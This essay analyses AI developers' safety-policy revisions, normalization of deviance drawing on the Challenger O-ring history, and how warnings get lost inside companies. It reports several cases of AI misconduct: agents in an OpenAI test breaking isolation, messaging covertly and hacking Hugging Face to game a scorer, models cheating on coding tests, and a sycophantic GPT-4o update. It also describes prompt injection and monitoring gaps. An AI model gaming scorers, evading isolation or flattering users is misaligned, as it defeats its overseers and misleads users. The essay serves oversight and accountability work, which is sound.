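A developer can avoid crossing a capability threshold by moving it, or it can keep the threshold and promise to do less once it is reached. Either change might be an improvement. Counting Anthropic's eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026 wouldn't show whether they were improvements, since they often loosened some rules while tightening others.

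### Keeping a revision log

An outsider can keep a log instead, recording seven things about each change:

1. The old wording.
2. The new wording.
3. The date.
4. How close the company's best model was to the old line, including unreleased models if possible.
5. The reason the company gave.
6. Whether the company had given that reason before it became convenient.
7. Who gains.

In May 2025, Anthropic slightly loosened its ASL-3 standard eight days before it had to comply. The standard includes security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the threats it covers, highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On May 14, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. On May 22, it released Claude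 Opus 4, the first model to need the standard.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards) than through theft. It cited no new evidence for this. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, later wrote that colleagues had disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Feasibility may therefore also have been a reason.

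A policy revision just before a model release can be evidence of bias, but honest companies may revise then too. If a company releases a major model every 13 weeks and revises its policy at random times, about 15% of its revisions will fall in the two weeks before a release (2 ÷ 13). If half of a biased company's revisions fall in that window, the likelihood ratio is about 3. But an honest company will also notice unclear wording when it first has to apply a standard, which may be just before a release. If that raises the honest company's share to 30%, the ratio drops to 1.7.

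### The end of the commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the development or delay the release of new models whenever its safety measures fell behind its ability to build models. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

| Version | Commitment | If rivals are less careful |
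|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause when safeguards fall behind | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Don't train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general commitment to pause alone | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if its rivals can show strong safety measures |

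In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic divided its safeguards into plans it would carry out regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It kept its existing protections, but Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that security against theft by state-backed attackers, which the old policy required at higher capability levels, became one of the recommendations. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it can change.

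Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 exception already made every commitment conditional in principle. Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay because of its lead only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If it is unsure about its competitors, its lead doesn't require it to wait.

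### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0. He says these policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that governments could later require, and create agreement about the risks. Getting a company to pause on its own was never a core goal for him.

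He thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Making Claude hard to jailbreak for weapons work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. The results for security were more mixed. Staff worked hard to protect model weights, but he worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have defended against more kinds of attack.

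The next level was harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, a model would cross the threshold for helping state weapons programs or for dramatically speeding up AI development. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full protection soon.

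He says this also put pressure on the risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company while doing the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

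Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that a company had a motive to find its models safe. Karnofsky's admission is more informative than his reassurance, because someone in a self-deceived company would also think its decisions had been reasonable. But the admission doesn't fully explain the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic followed up only on the more alarming answers. The survey concerned the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument and security that Anthropic already had, so the pressure to find the model safe should have been much weaker.

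Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest now that an unwelcome finding no longer risks triggering a pause. If he is right, Anthropic should admit to more danger after February 2026 than it would have before. It has since judged that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed a weapons threshold, and it raised its misalignment rating in August. Both changes fit his prediction, but newer models may also be more dangerous. Anthropic already had the safeguards required at the weapons threshold, so admitting the crossing would have had few consequences under the old policy too.

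### The grey zone

Karnofsky's main argument from experience is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high. He once imagined a single threshold early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks a model could stay in the grey zone for a long time.

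Suppose a company must pause unless it can show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, while governments will act only if it can show that the chance is above 50%. A company whose honest estimate is 10% would have to stop, but could not persuade anyone else to. Karnofsky thinks the company would seem to be crying wolf.

Anthropic's example is biology, where it had been unable to determine how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

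This is a real finding about evaluations, supported by the ambiguous laboratory results. It explains why crossing a threshold might not persuade other companies or governments, but it does not show that a model in the grey zone is safe or that a company should proceed with one. In May 2025, Anthropic responded to the same kind of uncertainty by adding safeguards. It said it could do so without excessive burden, which might not be true at higher levels. The grey zone therefore can't justify version 3.0 without Anthropic's further claim that if it stopped alone, rivals would continue and the world would be less safe.

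### The dispute over broken promises

Many critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects similar statements by employees. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints lazy. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of AI companies, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like a sailor tied to the mast. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed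 hackers.

Critics argue that Anthropic benefited from this impression, for example when recruiting people worried about AI, and dropped the commitment when keeping it was about to become burdensome. They also see a pattern, because many people had earlier come to believe, partly from conversations with employees, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

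Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He saw the first policy as an early version that would change as people learned from it, and he wants critics to judge each change on its merits. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of that impression.

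Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agrees that critics took Hubinger's remark out of context but concedes their broader point. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas said that the first policy and many employees' statements presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and that this showed poor judgment. Thomas included himself in the criticism.

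A company can break a safety commitment after weighing the evidence fairly, so a broken commitment doesn't by itself show self-deception. Habryka thinks Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but still wants to hold it accountable for the promise. A company that keeps its commitments may also be deceiving itself about its models.

### Learning or convenience?

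The log gives some support to both sides.

| Entry | Version 3.0 | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 24, 2026, after about a year of internal discussion | Learning |
| Distance from the old line | No model had officially crossed it, but leaders thought one might within two years | Convenience, moderately |
| Reason | Ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too hard to provide alone | Mixed |
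| Stated earlier? | Anthropic allowed for careless rivals in 2024 but had rejected a similar excuse in 2023 | Mixed |
| Who gains | Anthropic avoids a possible pause, and the public learns more about its models | Convenience, weakly |

The threshold Anthropic was nearest to when it made the change would not have forced a pause. The timing looks bad because on February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. But the thresholds that might have forced a pause were further away, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. He chose to act early partly because a last-minute change would have looked worse.

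Some of the stated reasons are newer than others. Anthropic learned about the grey zone by testing models after 2023. The difficulty of stopping state hackers was less surprising. Karnofsky says that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought security at that level was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, but he hoped that companies would "figure something out". He also says that the lack of political support for regulation was already well known by 2026.

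Anthropic's evidence that the old requirements might be impossible is also weaker than it first appears. The company cites the research organization RAND, which describes its fifth and highest security level as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the old policy's minimum security standard with RAND's fourth level. The fifth level is still relevant because Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum. Even if the fifth level was impossible, though, Anthropic might have been able to reach the fourth.

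Some changes came without an explanation. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggest that Anthropic may have decided they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it cares about. That may be correct, but outsiders can't evaluate the company's reason because it never gave one.

Version 3.0 looks more like an honest retreat from an unrealistic promise than a biased reading of evidence about a particular model. Anthropic announced the change openly, before it needed to make it, and added disclosures that make its mistakes easier to find. If Anthropic deceived itself, it may have done so in 2023, when promising to pause required no sacrifice and made the company attractive to people who worried about AI. Some employees seem to have believed the promise. Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one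 day force a pause. The prediction market Habryka created on the question has since fallen to about 0%.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI also said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause despite these conditions.

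This exception is narrower than Anthropic's change because OpenAI can't use it until a rival has released a dangerous system, which outsiders can see. Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected rivals to advance without strong safeguards, while acknowledging that this situation "has not yet arisen". However, OpenAI would itself decide whether it had met its conditions. Once a rival's dangerous system is available, almost any company can argue that it adds little to the overall risk.

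In the same update, OpenAI stopped evaluating its models specifically for persuasion, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reason unconvincing because OpenAI's previous framework had included a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The update also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities.

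Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The two companies may honestly disagree about whether manipulation can cause severe enough harm to justify the category. Still, Google DeepMind's decision shows that a developer could reasonably keep it, so OpenAI needs more than a definition to explain removing it. The two companies' positions on careless rivals are more alike. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

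OpenAI is also a counterexample to Karnofsky's worry that heavy consequences discourage companies from admitting danger. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which can be costly. Yet on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. This is one case, and news of a very capable model may also attract customers, but it shows that a strict threshold doesn't always lead to denial.

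### Anthropic's later changes

Apart from its revisions to the research-speed threshold, Anthropic made both stricter and more lenient changes after February. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it committed to disclosing when it had redacted a public risk report. But it stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, while the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change could leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

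The change to the threshold for advanced chemical and biological weapons, made on May 26, is harder to classify.

| Version | Who the model helps | How much help counts | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | State weapons programs with moderate resources and experts | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Not specified |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly helps them make or obtain and use weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 |
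| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May revision is stricter about harm, because it covers weapons that would be no worse than COVID-19. It is probably more lenient about ability, because a model can significantly help a team without replacing a rare specialist. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", so a reader can't tell what Anthropic had learned.

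Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 against the May wording of the threshold when it concluded that the model could not replace specialized expertise. A model that cannot replace that expertise could still meet the February threshold if it significantly helped an expert team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. An outsider should therefore ask Anthropic to judge the same model against both versions.

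Anthropic had less reason to weaken this threshold in May than it would have had a year earlier, because crossing it had already come to require less of the company. Anthropic had expected the 2025 version to require its next level of safeguards. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold instead meant extending its existing protections to more uses, studying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising policymakers.

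### When to treat a revision as evidence of bias

A revision looks like learning when the company can point to a finding that would have led it to tighten the rule had the result been the opposite. For example, if a trial shows that a biology test greatly exaggerates what novices can do, the company might raise the score that triggers safeguards. It should be equally ready to lower that score if the test turns out to underestimate what they can do. Infeasibility can also be a good reason to change a commitment, but dropping a requirement the company can't meet doesn't make the model any safer, so the company's risk rating should not fall as a result.

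The strongest sign of bias would be a new definition that keeps a model below a threshold it would otherwise have crossed, supported by a reason nobody at the company had mentioned before the test results arrived. To help detect this, a developer could assess each new model under both the old and new wording for a year after every revision. If both wordings always led to the same conclusion, the change would have made little practical difference so far. If only the old wording would have triggered safeguards, the company would have to explain why those safeguards were no longer needed.

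Developers could also write down the conditions for a pause without promising never to change them. Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and says he may publish a version of it. If he gave it to an outside reviewer now, the reviewer could later check whether the conditions had changed as they came closer to being met. Mowshowitz, as a critic, has already made a similar commitment by promising to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company.

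## Tracking how anomalous model behavior is classified over time

An organization can lower its standards without rewriting any policy if its staff get used to behavior they would once have treated as a failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger disaster. It begins when engineers find something the design did not allow for, analyze it, decide the risk is acceptable and carry on. When a slightly worse case turns up, they compare it with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design, so the change looks small.

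### The O-ring record

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened after hot gas reached them.

| Date | Finding | Classification | Limit or argument for flying |
|---|---|---|---|
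| November 1981 | Gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | None; nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight | None |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | No remedial action required | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot got past a main ring, and heat affected a backup ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" | The backup ring would still work |
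| April 1985 | A main ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | A launch constraint, which the project manager waived for every later flight | A stronger leak test would catch rings that could not seal |
| January 23, 1986 | No new finding | Closed, which managers later called a clerical error | Thiokol was working on a better seal |

Challenger launched five days after the last entry, and a booster joint failed.

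The erosion of 0.171 inches was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to the project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this cast doubt on the whole analysis. Mulloy replied that the limit was based on the assumption that the main ring would seal, and that the stronger leak test would now make sure the ring could. But the test forced air through the joint, and NASA and Thiokol both knew that this blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

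The joint that destroyed Challenger was a different type, connecting two segments of the booster. No ring recovered from those joints ever showed deeper erosion than the 0.053 inches found in 1981. Anyone who tracked only erosion depth in these joints would have seen no deterioration in more than four years.

The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had damaged rings and saw no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

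(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. The cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight.

### Did anyone knowingly gamble?

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman asked why managers thought losing a shuttle was a thousand times less likely than working engineers did. The managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, which meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate of a solid rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

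Officials often cited earlier successes as evidence of safety. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, the probability of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99²⁴). If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the probability was almost 100%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the managers' figure is therefore only about 1.3, far too small to settle a thousandfold disagreement.

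Officials also reasoned that they had a safety factor of three, because the erosion was only a third as deep as it would have to be to break the seal. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers had not planned for any cracks, so the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan began by looking for misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules. She concluded that people had largely followed the rules, including NASA's procedures for granting waivers, and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. The commission was harsher, finding that managers at Thiokol and at the NASA center that managed the boosters knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of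 the center. The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters for diagnosing self-deception, because managers who knew and said otherwise were lying, while those who only should have known may have believed what they signed.

Feynman was not sure either. He wrote that officials had "fooled themselves", but also that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, whether for internal or external purposes.

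Normalization also doesn't always involve self-deception, which requires a motive. People can get used to a fault just by seeing it often. There is some evidence of a motive at NASA. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, an official waived the rule that such parts need a working backup. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this. But not everyone who helped downgrade the problem believed it was minor. The Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told the commission that he had proposed closing a problem his own team was still trying to fix "because I was asked to do it."

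### Keeping an anomaly log

An assessor can keep a similar record for AI models. For each kind of anomaly, it should list the first sighting, the label the developer chose, the limit the developer stated, how often and how severely the behavior recurred, and whether the developer later changed that limit. It should also include the conditions and the number of runs without the behavior, because NASA's managers missed the effect of cold by leaving out the undamaged flights.

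Suppose a developer's system cards report how often three successive models cheat on a coding test, perhaps by finding the answers instead of writing the program. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Label | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Rare | Investigate above 3% |
| B | 4% | Slightly more common than in A | Investigate above 5% |
| C | 7% | In line with recent models | None |

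Model C cheats three and a half times as often as when the behavior was first observed, even though each label sounds reasonable when a model is compared with the previous one. The developer also raised its limit after a model exceeded it, then removed the limit altogether.

Before concluding that standards have slipped, the assessor should check how the developer detected the cheating. If its monitors caught 40% of cases in Models A and B but 80% in Model C, the true cheating rates were 5%, 10% and about 9%. Model C would then have cheated slightly less often than Model B, and the developer would look worse mainly because it had improved its monitoring. Running the newest monitor on stored transcripts from the older models would settle this.

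A limit can also shift when the definition of what it counts changes, even if the number stays the same. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's main engines, some people argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and Feynman noted that by this definition no engine had ever failed. An AI developer could similarly start by counting every attempt to cheat and later count only the successful ones. The log should therefore quote the definition used for each entry.

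### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after reasoning that it was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They had misjudged the scorer, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

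The technical report that OpenAI published the same day describes several earlier signs.

| Date | What staff knew | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders found agents in a hacking test using an internal software service as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
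| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials, fixed known flaws and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |

By July 8, the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

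The June 27 decision looks most like normalization, because responders had identified the behavior and still let the test continue. OpenAI's account doesn't include their reasons or any limit beyond which they would have stopped it. The July 5 response was much more forceful, but it treated the episode mainly as a security flaw in one piece of software. The fix closed the route the agents had used but didn't change their tendency to look for others. NASA similarly responded to its worst O-ring damage by fixing what it took to be the immediate cause.

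Poor communication could explain much of this instead. If the people who noticed the message board in May did not make the decisions in July, each group may have seen only a single odd event, and nobody necessarily accepted a series of worsening anomalies. Vaughan's account applies only if an organization remembers the earlier case and uses it as a baseline, and there is little sign that OpenAI did.

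OpenAI's technical report says that some of the early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its public summary says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI classifies the agents' cheating as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this a common problem that affects all current leading language models. That may be accurate, but the same label covers both looking up an answer on a public website and breaking into another company's servers. If an assessor recorded only the label, the July attack would look like another case of a common problem.

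The frequency of anomalous behavior could also have been misleading. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

Tolerating an anomaly can be riskier with an AI model than with a rocket, because training can reinforce the anomaly. A successful flight doesn't make a rocket's O-rings erode more on the next one. But OpenAI found that some agents had received high scores in training for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, which made similar behavior more likely later.

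Impossible tasks seem to have played the part that cold weather played for the O-rings. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The first attempt that OpenAI describes to get around the internet restrictions came on May 8, and it also involved a task the agent could not complete with its tools. A log of such conditions might have led staff to remove these tasks, or to watch them more closely, before July.

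These events were less predictable than they may seem in hindsight. METR had already concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months. OpenAI took part in that assessment, so it had a general warning. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, found parts of it surprising and called it "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence.

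Nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later, and the earlier training incidents were outside the review's scope. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes from the company's own account, which is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company, but may be incomplete.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe enough, they would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show the alert was false. OpenAI had also not been running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitors would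 have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### A gap nobody noticed

For eleven months, nobody noticed that Anthropic was not running its biological-weapons filters on contractor chats. This differs from cases where people analyze a gap and decide it is acceptable. An anomaly log kept during those months would have had no entry for the missing filters.

The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August report, though most coverage led with the higher misalignment rating. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap also led Anthropic to revise its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though the risk remained no higher than "low". A company normalizing the problem would more likely have kept the old rating and argued that the gap didn't matter. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes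 at least as bad as those in the report, but not that Anthropic would disclose them all.

An assessor has to check coverage to find a gap like this. For each safeguard, the developer should list every route by which people or programs reach the model, then confirm that the safeguard runs on each one. A reviewer who thought to look at contractor chats would probably have found the gap by checking just one. If reviewers sampled at random instead, and contractor chats made up one in a thousand of all chats, they would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one contractor chat.

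The gap is an anomaly that belongs in the log. If Anthropic finds another unfiltered route next year and describes it as similar to the one in 2025, it will be treating the first gap as a baseline.

### When tolerating a fault is reasonable

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, such as an email or a web page. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that AI companies were normalizing this danger, and Willison (2025) quotes and endorses his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. According to Rehberger, companies know that a model may not follow its instructions consistently, especially under attack, yet they increasingly let its output trigger important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they reason that "it worked last time" and relax or skip human oversight, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

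An agent that has handled 10,000 emails without trouble may never have faced an attack. If ten of the emails contained attacks and the agent resisted them all, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Real attackers can also keep changing their methods until one works, so the past rate may not hold.

One objection is that tolerating known, bounded faults is ordinary engineering, because every complex product has defects and a company that stopped work for each one would never release anything. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's work to AI but accept that organizations cannot eliminate risk, though they can reduce it. They also recommend generally assuming that the people who run a system act in good faith. They argue that the hazards behind many famous disasters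 were well known beforehand. But staff in any large organization also know about many faults that never hurt anyone, so knowing about a fault beforehand is weak evidence that tolerating it was unreasonable.

Feynman's appendix suggests how to tell the difference. Aviation regulators were considering letting engines run for a while after a crack had started, provided engineers had thoroughly tested the materials and could predict the crack's growth from established models, within a range they had experience with. The shuttle's main engine met none of these conditions, but its engineers studied its serious failures closely and solved many of the problems. Of 16 such failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 came in the first half and three in the second. O-ring damage, by contrast, became more common over time while engineers still disagreed about how the joint behaved.

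Prompt injection doesn't meet those conditions either, because nobody can put a reliable upper bound on how often an inventive attacker will succeed. But a company can limit the damage. If an agent can only draft email replies for a person to read and send, a hidden instruction may do little more than produce a strange draft. Tolerating the fault is then defensible, and the log should record the agent's permissions as the reason. If the company later lets the agent send emails or make payments by itself, the old label no longer applies, even if attacks don't succeed more often.

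## Tracing what happens to internal warnings

Staff often notice a problem before it does any harm, but the person who could act on it may never hear about it, or may hear a much milder version. Some OpenAI employees, for example, knew about the agents' message board in May 2026, while the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not. An investigator can follow a warning from the person who saw the problem to the person who made the decision by asking:

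1. What did the person who saw the problem say, and in what words?
2. How did each later person word it?
3. What evidence did people set against it?
4. Who could overrule it, and had they read the original?
5. What did anyone write down at the time?

Messages and notes written before the outcome are better evidence than interviews held after it. Once a product has failed, people who had only a vague worry may remember giving a clear warning, and those who dismissed a warning may remember it as less clear than it was.

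### How warnings soften

Here is an invented example of a warning on its way up a company.

| Writer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tester | "I said I'd stopped taking my medication, and it congratulated me." |
| Team lead | "Some testers found the model too agreeable about health." |
| Launch reviewer | "Minor concerns about tone." |
| Author of the executive summary | "No blocking issues." |

None of this requires anyone in the chain to lie. The team lead combines several reports and drops the example to save space. The reviewer chooses "tone" because it is the closest category on the form. The summary lists only problems that can block a launch, and the company's rules don't let tone problems block one. Each writer also knows less about the conversation than the one before, so more cautious wording feels more honest. As a result, the executive can't tell from the summary that the model encouraged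 someone to do something dangerous.

If the detail that makes a warning serious has an 80% chance of getting through each of the three handovers, it reaches the executive only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Summaries lose detail from good news as well as bad, so a softened warning doesn't by itself show self-deception. An investigator should also trace a piece of good news through the same people. If "users in one small trial liked it" becomes "users love it" while the medication story becomes "minor concerns", the company is treating the two kinds of news differently.

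### Why silence isn't agreement

Suppose ten people test a model, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a certain problem if it exists. If everyone who notices it speaks up, all ten will stay silent about a real problem only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). If only 30% of those who notice it speak up, each tester has a 12% chance of reporting it, and all ten will stay silent 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰).

An executive who initially sees a 20% chance of a problem and then hears no objections should lower that estimate to about 0.2% in the first company but only to 6.5% in the second, assuming that the testers act independently and never raise false alarms. Executives who don't know how willing their staff are to speak up can't tell which estimate applies to their company.

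People may keep quiet because they think the launch is already settled, assume someone senior knows, can't say exactly what is wrong, or fear for their jobs. The written record can also make reluctance look like agreement. At Morton Thiokol, an engineer proposed closing the O-ring problem because someone had asked him to, and the document he left seemed to show he was satisfied. A company can reduce uncertainty about what testers think by asking each of them, in writing, whether they would release the model and what worries them most.

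### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, answers some of the five questions.

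| Question | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Original warning | Some expert testers indicated that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. |
| Later wording | "Subjective flags" |
| Evidence against it | Automated tests generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model |
| Who overruled it | "We", without names or positions |
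| Records from the time | None quoted |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its testers had also sensed something wrong with this model, but apparently nobody connected their concerns to the known risk before launch.

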